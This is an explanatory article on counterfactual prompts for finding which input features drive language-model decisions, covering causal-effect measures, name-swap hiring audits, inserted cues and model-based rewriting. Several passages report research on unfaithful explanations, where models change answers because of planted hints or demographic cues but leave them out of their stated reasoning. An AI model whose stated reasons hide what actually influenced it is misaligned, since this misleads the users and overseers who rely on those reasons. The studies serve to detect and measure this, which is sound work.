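# Automatic counterfactual prompts for finding which input features drive a model's decisions

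## What a counterfactual prompt is and what it measures

A counterfactual prompt is a copy of a prompt with one feature removed or changed and everything else kept the same. Researchers give both versions to a language model and compare the responses. If some behaviour is common in responses to the original and rare in responses to the copy, the feature helped to produce it. The method predates language models. Economists test employers for discrimination by sending out CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and many studies of hiring software copy that design. Researchers also use counterfactual prompts to trace a model's mistakes to their triggers, and to check whether a model's stated reasons for an answer are the ones that influenced it.

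In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe an example from CHIVE, their automated pipeline for finding and testing odd behaviour. A prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script defined a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses to the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues then renamed the parameters a and b, leaving the arithmetic and every call to the function unchanged, and the error appeared in only one of 30 new responses.

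Gemma is the *target model*, the model whose decisions need explaining. The *feature* is the input property that might affect those decisions, here parameter names that suggest a range. The *edit* is the text change that removes the feature, here renaming the parameters. The *behaviour rate* is the share of sampled responses that show the behaviour, 26 in 30 before the edit and 1 in 30 after. The *effect* is the difference between the two rates, a fall of 83 percentage points.

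An edit is easily confused with the feature it changes, but a single edit isn't enough to identify that feature. Replacing the names "max" and "min" with "a" and "b" suppressed the error, which may have been caused by those two words or by descriptive names in general. Karvonen and colleagues then tried other names. "Upper" and "lower" still triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so they could describe the feature as names that suggest a range.

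The behaviour also needs an exact definition. Before any editing began, the pipeline fixed one yes/no question about the response, roughly whether it puts the top of the range at or near max, and a separate model answered that question for every response in every batch. Using the same question throughout makes the rates comparable. However, under this wording a response that never mentions the range counts as a "no", just like a correct one, so the fall from 26 to 1 shows that the error almost disappeared, but not how many of the other 29 responses got the range right.

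### Why one pair of responses is not enough

A language model normally picks each word at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. The same prompt can therefore produce the behaviour on one run and not on the next. For example, Gemma avoided the error in four of the original responses.

At the measured rates, a tester who drew one response per version would see an error on the original and none on the copy about 84% of the time, so roughly one tester in six would miss a very large effect. A single pair is much less reliable for weaker effects. If an edit lowers a behaviour rate from 60% to 40%, one pair of responses shows the behaviour only on the original 36% of the time, no difference 48% of the time, and the behaviour only on the edited copy 16% of the time. More responses help, but the margin of error on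 the difference between two rates near 50% is still about 44 points either way with ten responses per version and about 25 with thirty.

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, illustrate the problem using a prompt that asks for a horrible short story about a dog. They ran it 100 times on GPT-2, an early language model, and scored the sentiment of each story. Most stories were negative and some were positive. Without the word "horrible", the average score rose above zero, but a good number of stories were still negative. Removing the word therefore shifts the distribution of sentiment but doesn't reliably make a story positive. Which summary of the distribution to compare depends on what the tester cares about. An average suits sentiment, but if a prompt produces toxic text in 3 or 4 percent of cases, the share of toxic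 responses is a better measure because those cases barely change the average toxicity score.

A counterfactual is usually a claim about what a particular response, on a particular occasion, would have been if the prompt had been different. Resampling the model on an edited prompt gives a new response on a new occasion, so it is unclear why this should count as a counterfactual about the original response.

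Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that it does. He represents the model as a chain of random variables, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), where the probabilities for each token depend on everything before it, prompt included. Seeing a response to the actual prompt tells us what the model happened to do after that prompt. Change the prompt, and every later token has a different history, so the observation carries no information about it. Formally, if prompt x produced response y, then for any different prompt x*:

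P*(Y* = y* | Y = y, X = x, X* = x*) = P(Y = y* | X = x*)

The left side is the probability that the response *would have been* y*, given what actually happened. The right side is the ordinary probability of getting y* from the edited prompt. Beckers calls this the simple semantics. In practice, it means that anyone who can run the model can produce its counterfactuals. Estimating the probabilities by repeated runs is feasible only when there are few possible outputs, which is another reason to reduce free text to a yes or a no.

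Two earlier groups, led by Chatzi and by Ravfogel, instead treat the model as deterministic once its random draws are known, and hold those draws fixed while the prompt changes. This makes the counterfactual response closer to the actual one, which is useful for some purposes, but it requires access to the sampling machinery, which is not available for the popular commercial models. Beckers adds that the observed probabilities fit many different deterministic models, which imply different counterfactuals. Take the fall from 60% to 40% again. On the deterministic view, the edit could have corrected anything from a third to all of the bad responses, and more sampling cannot determine the true share. A tester who only wants the effect can ignore that question, because an effect compares two rates and doesn't require pairing individual responses. However, the tester then cannot say that the feature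 caused a particular response.

### Individual and average effects

Write f(x) for what the target model does with text x, whether that is a behaviour rate, a probability for each possible label, or a score. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for methods that explain model decisions, define the individual causal concept effect of changing a feature C from c to c′ as

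ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), ε] − f(x)

E is an expected value. The symbol ε stands for everything about the text that the feature has no influence on, such as who is writing and how the text is laid out. The expression do(C = c′) means that somebody sets the feature to c′, as opposed to looking for texts that already have it. In practice the estimate is f of the edited text minus f of the original, which for randomNum comes to −0.83. The average causal concept effect covers a whole population of texts:

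CaCE(c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

The "do" matters because texts with and without a feature may also differ in other ways. Comparing two groups of existing texts takes less work than editing, but it mixes the effects of those differences with the effect of the feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) explain this problem in *RATE* for reward models, which score responses and whose scores developers use to train other models. Suppose the negative texts in a collection also contain more typos. The gap in average score between positive and negative texts then includes the penalty for typos, and it can be large even if the reward model ignores sentiment.

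Even with proper edits there is more than one average. Let W be 1 for texts that have the feature to begin with and 0 for texts that lack it. Let R(1) be the score of a text with the feature and R(0) the score of the same text without it. Reber and colleagues distinguish

ATE = E[R(1) − R(0)], over all texts

ATT = E[R(1) − R(0) | W = 1], over texts that have the feature

ATU = E[R(1) − R(0) | W = 0], over texts that lack it

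The names come from medicine, where the treated and the untreated are patients. The overall average is a weighted mean of the other two, with weights equal to the share of texts in each group. (The sign convention differs from the one above. Reber and colleagues subtract "without" from "with", so an edit that removes a feature and lowers a score has a negative ICaCE and a positive ATT.)

These averages differ when the texts that have a feature differ from those that lack it in ways that change the feature's effect. Suppose 200 of 1,000 accountants' CVs mention a Muslim organisation, and those 200 come mostly from very experienced people whom the model invites to interview almost regardless. The mention lowers their invitation rate by 2 percentage points, while adding it to the other 800 CVs would lower their rate by 10. The average reduction over all 1,000 is then 8.4 points. An auditor who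 only deletes the mention edits only the 200 CVs that have it, and so will report 2. Both figures are correct, but 2 points is the effect on applicants who currently mention the organisation, whereas 8.4 points is how much the model would penalise applicants in general.

Opposite effects can also cancel in an average. If a feature raises the rate by 40 points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 40 on the rest, its average effect is zero. Toker and colleagues therefore also report a sensitivity score, which adds up the absolute values of the individual effects. This works well when f is an exact probability. When f is a rate estimated from a few responses, taking absolute values makes sampling noise look like sensitivity, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel.

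### What it means to remove a feature

For an accountant's CV with the line "Treasurer, Eastside Muslim Youth Club, 2019–2023", the instruction "Remove the applicant's religion" can mean at least four different edits.

| Kind of removal | What happens to the CV | What the comparison contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The line goes | Post and religion, against neither |
| Neutral replacement | "Treasurer, Eastside Youth Club, 2019–2023" | Religion mentioned, against religion unmentioned |
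| Reversal | "Treasurer, Eastside Christian Youth Club, 2019–2023" | One religion, against another |
| Withdrawal of an addition | Starting from the neutral version, the experimenter adds "I am an active member of my local mosque", then takes it out | The added sentence, against the CV as it stood |

Choosing between deletion and neutral replacement can change the sign of the result. Suppose the target model invites this applicant in 40% of responses, in 30% after deletion, and in 52% after neutral replacement. The religious reference was hurting the applicant, but deletion makes it look helpful because it also removes the four years as a treasurer, which were helping.

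Neutral replacement and reversal can also give different results. *FAIRE* (2025), a study of race and gender bias in CV scoring, compared original CVs with versions that carried male or female signals. For finance jobs, GPT-4o gave the originals an average of 4.29, the male versions 4.11 and the female versions 4.15. Adding either signal appears to lower the score by at least 0.14 points, but the male and female versions differ by only 0.04. The 0.04 difference is the better measure of whether the model prefers men, because the larger drops may have more to do with adding material to a CV than with gender.

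Some features have no neutral state. A patient can have no headache, but Toker and colleagues point out that changing gender replaces one value with another, and neither value is "absent", so they call erasing such a feature ill-defined. Reversing a feature is difficult when the text starts out neutral. Reber and colleagues had a model rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive, then rewrite the result to be negative, and got back a question about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

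Withdrawal is the only one of the four that is exact by construction, because the experimenter knows which words were added. A sentence added in this way is called a *cue*. Karvonen and colleagues describe the common form, in which an exam question includes a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" and the experimenter tests whether removing the remark changes the answer. The drawback is that the experimenter has to choose the feature in advance and plant it. In the CV example, withdrawal measures the effect on a CV that originally lacked the sentence, so an average over many such CVs estimates the ATU and may be a poor guide to applicants who mention their religion unprompted.

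Each row of the table still allows many wordings. *Compared to What?* (2026) connects this to an old problem in causal inference, which is that a variable has no single "effect" if it can take its new value in several ways with different consequences. The paper takes three remedies from that literature. A tester can narrow the intervention until the remaining variation makes no difference, for example by testing the word "Muslim" in the name of a club and claiming nothing about religion in general. A tester can also try many wordings and show that the effect is stable across them, which is roughly what the extra parameter names did for randomNum. Or a tester can report an average over wordings and state the conditions under which it is meaningful. Reber and colleagues think some ambiguity is unavoidable, and the evidence gives me no reason to disagree.

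### Confounders, mediators, and two kinds of effect

Some features of a person influence others. One of the three data sets in LIBERTy consists of CV-style personal statements, and Toker and colleagues expressed the causal links between the features in them as equations. Gender influences education, education influences work experience, and age influences both. GPT-4o then turned each set of feature values into a statement. The links loosely follow American labour statistics and are not meant to describe the world exactly.

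When the feature being tested is work experience, gender is a *confounder*, because it influences experience and also influences the text by other routes. An edit that lengthens the applicant's career has to leave gender unchanged, or part of gender's effect will be attributed to experience. When the feature being tested is gender, work experience is a *mediator*, because gender influences experience, which in turn influences the decision. The tester can hold experience fixed to measure the *direct effect* of gender, or let experience change as gender would have changed it to measure the *total effect*.

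Direct and total effects can require very different counterfactual prompts. In the LIBERTy equations, switching from female to male adds 0.4 to an education score, which is rounded to a level, and each extra level of education adds 0.3 to an experience score, which is also rounded. A woman with scores of 1.2 and 1.3 has a bachelor's degree and 6 to 10 years of experience. For a direct effect, the edited statement describes a man with the same degree and experience. For a total effect, both scores rise to 1.6, so the edited statement describes a man with a master's degree and 11 to 25 years of experience. A model that didn't use gender would still tend to rate this man higher than the woman.

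In the benchmark's results, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 0.208 to gender in these statements, compared with 0.432 for DeBERTa, a smaller model that Toker and colleagues trained on the data. They suspect that developers trained GPT-4o to disregard demographic details. But because the score reflects total effects, a model could also get a low score by giving little weight to an extra degree.

Most hiring audits measure direct effects. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) took 60 CVs in a Japanese setting and presented each under twelve male and twelve female names, with every qualification unchanged. This design is right for testing whether equal CVs get equal treatment, but it cannot show how men and women fare when their CVs differ, as they do in a real pool of applicants.

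*PopResume* (2026) estimates both and splits the total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through the mediators. For registered nurses, GPT-4o-mini had a total effect of only 0.230 because a direct effect of 1.893 and an indirect effect of −1.663 mostly cancelled. For Mistral-7B, the direct effect was 3.420 and the total effect was −1.645, so which group the model appears to favour depends on which effect an auditor uses.

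An effect is "direct" only relative to the mediators people have considered. *Thought Branches* (2025) looked for mediators in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, by comparing responses to CVs from a Black woman and a white man. Across eight CVs, the presence of certain kinds of sentence, such as remarks that the candidate was overqualified, accounted for an average of 77.5% of the total effect. This estimate comes from a regression, not from experiments on the sentences themselves, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs.

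### Two neighbouring tasks

Much of the literature on explaining AI decisions uses "counterfactual" in a different sense, to mean the smallest change to an input that would flip the decision. For example, a bank might tell a customer that it would have approved a loan $16,000 smaller. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model label a text, rewrite the text as little as possible so that the label flips, and then label the rewrite. This approach looks for an edit that produces a chosen outcome. Measuring a feature's effect instead requires choosing the edit first and observing what the model does, so it can also show that the feature made no difference.

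Whether a feature flips the decision is a poor measure of its importance. A feature that moves the rate of invitation from 51% to 49% flips the majority decision, while one that moves it from 95% to 60% does not. Several different edits can also flip the same decision. Goethals and colleagues search for minimal sets of words whose masking brings a score below a threshold, and in their test of political leaning with Llama 3.1 they found about three such sets per prompt, most of them a single word. They used ten responses per candidate set and a threshold of five in ten. At that sample size, an unedited prompt with a true rate of 60% falls below the threshold about one time in six, so a search over many words will select some that have no effect.

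The other neighbouring task is to explain the computation inside the model, by tracing circuits or altering its internal representations. Counterfactual prompts require no access to the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are claims about behaviour, which further experiments on prompts can test. Yet in their sample explanation for randomNum, Gemma relies on the parameter names "rather than tracing the arithmetic". The experiments support the part about the names, but renaming parameters cannot show whether Gemma traces the arithmetic when the parameters are called a and b, because that is a question about its internal workings.

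## Editing with templates and inserted cues

The most predictable way to make a counterfactual prompt is to decide in advance which characters in the text will change and have a short program change them. A *template* is a text with a slot that the program fills with different values, such as men's and women's names. The program can also insert a cue into an ordinary prompt. Either way, anyone who reads the program can see exactly how the two versions differ. Most problems with these methods arise because it is harder to establish how the target model interprets that difference.

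The template comes from the economists' audits with name-swapped CVs. In an influential 2004 study in Boston and Chicago, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that CVs with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than CVs with typically Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a gap of 1.6 points. Researchers also applied the design to language software. In 2018 Kiritchenko and Mohammad filled sentences such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTION WORD]" with male and female terms to test whether sentiment-scoring programs treated the two alike.

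In the best-known experiment with inserted cues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added text that suggested a particular answer to a question. This shifted the models' answers. According to the summary in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the models' chains of thought did not mention the added text.

### Filling a slot

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) publishes every string of its template for testing discrimination in hiring, lending and medical triage. It starts from 48 profiles of 40 to 75 words that omit names, pronouns, ages, locations, and any employer or school that would reveal a person's background. A program searches the profiles for any such details that remain, and a person checks whatever it flags, such as "40-year-old" describing a parking structure. Each prompt consists of a task sentence,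 a line for the name, the profile, and a request for a decision and a score. The program fills the name line six times, once each for a White, a Black and a Hispanic man and woman, drawing each name from a pool of five.

The core set combines 36 profiles, six names and five versions of the instruction into 1,080 prompts, and the whole experiment costs less than ten dollars per model. Most of the design work goes into the text that stays the same. If a profile is so strong that every applicant gets an interview, changing the name can't affect the decision, so Morla and colleagues made borderline cases the largest group.

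Because the prompts come in matched pairs, only pairs with different decisions carry information about the effect of the name. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs each, built around real job adverts. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, decided differently within 1,396 pairs. In 953 of them it invited only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual check for whether such a split could be chance, gives

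χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

where chance alone would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. An audit of this kind needs many pairs, however. With 200 pairs, a tester would expect about twelve disagreements, split eight to four, and a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven 39% of the time.

Another mistake can arise when a slot has more than two values, and Morla and colleagues found it in their own earlier draft. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores with the gap between two runs of the same prompt, and the first was about 2.4 times as large. But with normally distributed noise, the expected range of six draws is about 2.25 times that of two, so noise could explain nearly all of the apparent disparity.

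### What recent hiring audits found

In the study by Gao and colleagues, only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. The 13 models released since 2024 either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points.

The text around the slot can make the gap much larger. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first swapped names in a bare template and told the models not to discriminate. The four models they show for this setting had minimal bias. They then added details that a real employer's prompt might contain, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 points, always favouring Black over White and female over male candidates. This may be because a stricter standard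 makes borderline cases of candidates who would otherwise pass easily, though that wouldn't explain why a culture description has an effect.

Newer models show little demographic effect when tested with plain templates. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, among them GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with applications that differed only in the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. When the models ranked four candidates side by side, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic effect, or more. When Morla and colleagues found a consistent effect in hiring, names of White men scored lowest, by at most a few points out of 100. Recent audits that find an effect broadly agree on its direction, but its size depends heavily on the prompt.

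### What a name signals besides gender and race

A name swap changes only the name in the text, but it changes several features of the applicant. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate their 30 names without profiles. The volunteers recognised the intended race every time and the intended gender 97% of the time. They also read the Black names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings, but never read the White names that way. In 95% of ratings, they took the Hispanic names to belong to people born abroad, so Morla and colleagues refuse to interpret any result for those names as an effect of race. The figures are imprecise because they come from only ten volunteers, whom the researchers recruited themselves, but the gaps are too wide to ignore.

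Names also suggest a person's age. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the choice depended most on gender, then on the age associated with the name, then on its popularity, and least on race. Filling a blank isn't a hiring decision, so this doesn't show that a dated name hurts anyone's chances of an interview. But a tester who pairs names from different generations also changes the applicant's apparent age.

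Using several names per group helps keep the quirks of any one name from skewing the results, but it doesn't control for traits that most names in the group share, such as perceived status. Separating the effect of race from that of status would require names that differ in one but match in the other.

A name can also be too weak a signal. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of conveying a user's race to three models: a first name, an explicit statement, dialect and an earlier conversation. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99.3% of prompts with an explicit statement, but in only 8.6% to 35.6% of prompts with a name, depending on the list of names. If a name swap has no effect, the model may have disregarded race or may never have inferred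 it. The choice of signal could also reverse the result. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave racial gaps in clearly opposite directions. Names rarely disagreed with the majority of the signals, and did so less often than dialect.

Explicit labels have a drawback too, because developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, therefore ran the same medical cases with labels and with names. Across 24 model configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference that was significant after correction, so labels and names led to the same conclusion in this task. The estimates were precise for pain ratings but much less precise for opioid prescriptions, where the first of the two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 points.

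### How much the wording matters

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded seven templates from the 2018 sentiment test in 40 ways that kept the meaning. They classed each version by whether RoBERTa, a small language model they had trained to score sentiment, rated male sentences significantly higher, rated female sentences significantly higher, or showed no significant difference. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed class. That count somewhat overstates the problem, because only one of the thirteen reversed direction, and nine went from rating male sentences significantly higher to no significant difference, which can happen when an effect barely changes.

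In their fill-in-the-blank test, the model associated 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women when the template was "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]". Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports consistent findings from a wider set of models.

These models are far weaker than current ones, and some evidence suggests that simple paraphrase now matters less. Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their hiring audit with two rewordings of the instructions. When they compared Black and White names on the same applications, the rewording shifted the racial contrast by −0.01 points on a five-point scale. Their first comparison had shown a shift of −0.32, which seemed to reverse the contrast, but the Black and White names in it had come with different applications. Two paraphrases in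 one domain are too few to establish that paraphrase matters less, but the audit shows that an error in assembling the prompts can easily be mistaken for an effect of wording.

Some edits change what the surrounding text conveys instead of just paraphrasing it. The company details that Karvonen and Marks added, for example, gave the models new information about the job. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also found that assertive or communal words in a job advert altered the measured gender bias, and that inclusive language or talk of "cultural fit" altered the measured racial bias. The measurements may still be reliable, since a model can treat applicants differently for different jobs. In that case, there is no single effect to measure with a template.

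The wording of the edit also matters. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose features and the edits to test them, and ended up with six versions of "gender" for the same hiring task. Some swapped pronouns, some changed a first name (Neil became Neila), and some added an explicit marker such as "male Director". The table gives the advantage for women, in percentage points, wherever a version had a significant effect that the target model did not cite in its reasoning.

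| Version of "gender" | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | QwQ-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | – | – | – | 2.8 |
| B | – | 2.9 | 3.0 | – | 5.1 |
| C | – | – | 2.8 | – | – |
| D | – | – | – | – | 3.2 |
| E | – | – | 2.9 | 3.7 | – |
| F | – | – | – | 3.1 | 2.8 |

All eleven effects favour women, but a tester with just version D would have reported a bias only in Claude, and no single version would have revealed it in all five models. A dash can mean that the effect was not significant, that nobody tried that version on that model, or that the effect was significant but the model mentioned gender as a reason. The differences in effect size are less reliable than they look, because the researchers stopped some tests early when the evidence was strong, which tends to inflate the estimate.

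### Inserting a cue

Hase and Potts (*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, 2026) built twelve cues, each a sentence or mark that favours one answer to a multiple-choice question. Six are for training models to report a cue's influence, and six are held out for testing. They cut each question to two options, so any change of answer is a move towards or away from the option the cue favours. A program picks that option, choosing the wrong one 80% of the time, and inserts the cue. The model answers the question with and without it.

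The training cues mostly resemble a leaked answer or an expert's opinion. One adds the comment "# correct answer, do not show to LLM" after an option, another adds a tick, and two present a fabricated answer key. The last two attribute the answer to well-known professors. The held-out cues mostly have weaker sources. In one, the user remembers the answer from school, and in another, they got it from a ouija board. Others feature a young-earth creationist who is writing a book and an employee whose boss will fire them unless they can explain the answer by the afternoon.

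On average, the training cues changed the answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, 35% of the time, and the held-out cues changed them 16% of the time. Two runs of the same question with no cue gave different answers 4% of the time, so both averages are well above noise. The training cues probably had more effect because they cite stronger evidence, such as an answer key, while the held-out cues cite sources such as a ouija board.

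A flip rate also depends on which options the cues favour, because a cue cannot flip an answer that already matches it. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly without cues. If the cues favour the wrong option 80% of the time, they will differ from the model's original answer on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of questions, so even cues that always worked would flip only 74% of answers. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if the cues were wrong equally often and the models were about equally accurate.

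Removing a cue exactly doesn't isolate one feature if the cue contains several. Four of the twelve cues also ask the model to explain or justify the suggested answer. Asking why the answer is B is not quite the same task as asking which answer is right, and some of the flips may come from that change. A tester could check by keeping the request to explain or justify and varying the source of the suggested answer. Hase and Potts call the cues "somewhat artificial" and consider them better suited to testing whether explanations are faithful than to measuring how well monitoring would work in practice.

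An inserted cue can itself contain a slot. Karvonen and Marks edited anonymised CVs by adding a line that described the applicant as an active member of a college's alumni tech network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). The models' decisions changed depending on the college, but Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the line also signals prestige and region. Their best evidence that race was involved is that suppressing the models' internal representations of race reduced the difference in decisions.

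### When a template is enough

With a template, the tester has to choose the feature in advance, so a name-swapping audit could not have found the preference for Spanish speakers that Arcuschin and colleagues detected in one model's hiring decisions. No one would have written a template for Gemma's trouble with "max" and "min" either.

A template is enough to test a known feature if the feature is a short string with a fixed place in the prompt and the tester claims little beyond the effect of that string. Much CV screening software meets the first condition because it already pastes each CV into a fixed prompt. The auditor should use that prompt with the real job advert and a good number of borderline CVs, and try several names per group. The auditor also needs to rerun unchanged prompts, because some decisions can change even when the prompt doesn't, and an auditor counting changed decisions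 would otherwise attribute those changes to the name. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of such reruns. The result supports a claim about how the software treats applicants with these names, but a claim about race in general also needs consistent results from other signals of race.

Tone, dialect and career length are spread throughout a text, so testing them requires rewriting the text rather than filling a single slot in a template.

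## Having a language model rewrite the prompt

Suppose an accountant's personal statement mentions 15 years of experience, a team of six and a payroll system she introduced. A program could replace "15" with "3", but the rest of the statement would still describe a long career. A language model, here called the *rewriter*, can change all three passages together if the tester instructs it to shorten the applicant's career. Unlike with a template, the tester chooses only the instruction and then has to check the rewriter's changes.

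### From instruction to edited prompt

"Make this applicant sound less experienced" is a bad instruction. A rewriter could follow it by reducing the years, deleting achievements or making the tone less confident, and it might choose differently for each statement. A good instruction gives the feature's present value, its new value and a list of what must stay the same:

> The applicant has 15 years of experience as an accountant. Rewrite the statement so that she has 3. Adjust any detail that implies a longer career, such as the size of the teams she has led. Keep her age, gender, race, education and certificates the same, and keep the tone, structure and approximate length. Return only the edited statement.

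This instruction works only for applicants with long careers, so the tester also needs the reverse instruction, with the same list, for applicants with short careers. If a feature is either present or absent, the tester needs one instruction to remove it and one to add it, for example "Remove every mention of volunteering" and "Add one sentence saying that the applicant volunteers at a food bank on Saturdays". The second instruction has to specify what to add, because otherwise the rewriter might give one applicant a shift at a food bank and another the presidency of a charity.

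The list of features to hold fixed depends on whether the tester wants a direct or a total effect. In the LIBERTy equations, age and education confound the effect of experience and must stay the same for both kinds of effect. Certificates depend partly on experience, so they belong on the list only for a direct effect.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) tried both kinds of instruction on a patient's message that described a severe cough, a sore throat and a weakened sense of taste. They first asked GPT-4 to make the cough milder and keep the other two symptoms fixed. Both of the rewrites they print left the sentences about the throat and taste unchanged. They then asked it to keep only the taste problem fixed, and pointed out that a cough could affect the throat. One new rewrite still described painful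 swallowing, "though not severely so", and the other described a slight soreness that caused little pain. GPT-4 had to estimate how much a milder cough would help the throat, so a total effect measured this way depends partly on the rewriter's medical assumptions. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates may not match the real probabilities.

Another of their examples shows that other features can change when the instruction doesn't hold them fixed. GPT-4 received a tweet about feminism in the voice of a teenage girl, along with a description of the writer, and had to make it sound as if a farmer had written it. GPT-4 placed the writer in the fields, but it also replaced "OMG, like" with "Gosh" and "my stepmom" with "ma". The new writer sounds less like a teenager, so comparing the two tweets would mix the effect of her job with the effect of her age.

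Finally, a separate model that hasn't seen the instruction can check the edited text by reporting the value of each feature on the list. The tester then discards rewrites in which the intended feature didn't change or a feature meant to stay the same did. Gat and colleagues used small trained classifiers for this check, plus simple rules to catch empty outputs and refusals.

The checker makes mistakes too. Toker and colleagues trained a classifier that identified the features of CV statements correctly 94.4% of the time. Each statement has eight features, so if the errors were independent, the classifier would get at least one wrong in 37% of statements. A tester who keeps only the rewrites where all eight features check out will reject many good ones, so it helps to look at a sample of the rejects. The checker also can't detect a change to a feature that isn't on its list. This is one reason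 Reber and colleagues rewrite each text twice, so that side effects of rewriting appear in both versions.

### From trained editors to prompted models

Researchers trained earlier rewriters specifically to edit text. MiCE, which Ross, Marasović and Peters published in 2021, trained the language model T5 to fill gaps in a text to match a given label. It then varied the number of gaps to find a small edit that changed the target model's decision. Polyjuice, which Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues published the same year, was a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of similar sentences. Users chose the type of edit, such as negation or deletion.

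Neither system could follow an instruction such as "give her three years of experience". Gat and colleagues describe earlier automatic editing as limited to simple local changes, and the alternative was costly human editing. A tester can ask a general-purpose language model to change any feature they can describe. The model needs no training examples, although a few worked examples in the prompt can help.

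### Comparing rewrites with human edits

To check whether a rewriter produces accurate effects, researchers need reference effects to compare them with. For *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had people edit restaurant reviews to change the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambience or noise), for example from positive to negative. A target model then assigns a probability to each star rating, for both the original review and the human edit. The reference effect is the difference between these two sets of probabilities. Researchers can then score any other method of estimating that effect by how close it comes.

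The usual score is the *error distance*, where zero is perfect. It is the average of three distances between the estimated and the reference effect, which are the Euclidean distance, the cosine distance (which compares only their directions) and the difference between their lengths. For example, if an edit's reference effect on a CV model's labels of weak, qualified and outstanding is +0.4, 0 and −0.4, an estimate of +0.3, 0 and −0.3 has the right direction but is too small. Its three distances are 0.14, 0 and 0.14, so the error is 0.09. An estimate of the same size in the opposite direction has distances of 0.99, 2 and 0.14, so its error is 1.04.

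The main alternative to rewriting is *matching*, which retrieves an existing text. To estimate the effect of rude service on a review that praises the lobster and the décor, a matching program searches a pool of reviews for one that is also positive about the food and ambience but reports good service, then compares the target model's predictions for the two. Some programs look for identical values on the other features. Others convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for the text with the nearest embedding. Matching avoids artificial wording, but the two reviews describe different meals and come from different people, so a single match is a noisy comparison.

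Gat and colleagues tested both approaches on CEBaB with five target models. Rewriting was clearly better.

| Method | Average error, one text | Average error, ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

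Producing several rewrites of each text and averaging the effects helped every rewriter a little. Matching was much faster than ChatGPT, taking about a quarter of a second to process 100 reviews instead of about four minutes. Its accuracy depended on the pool. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, the error of their best matcher fell to 0.09, because it usually found the right edit when the pool contained one.

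They also proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always put the average effects of different features in the right order. The proof assumes that

f(rewrite) = f(true counterfactual) + ε, with E[ε] = 0,

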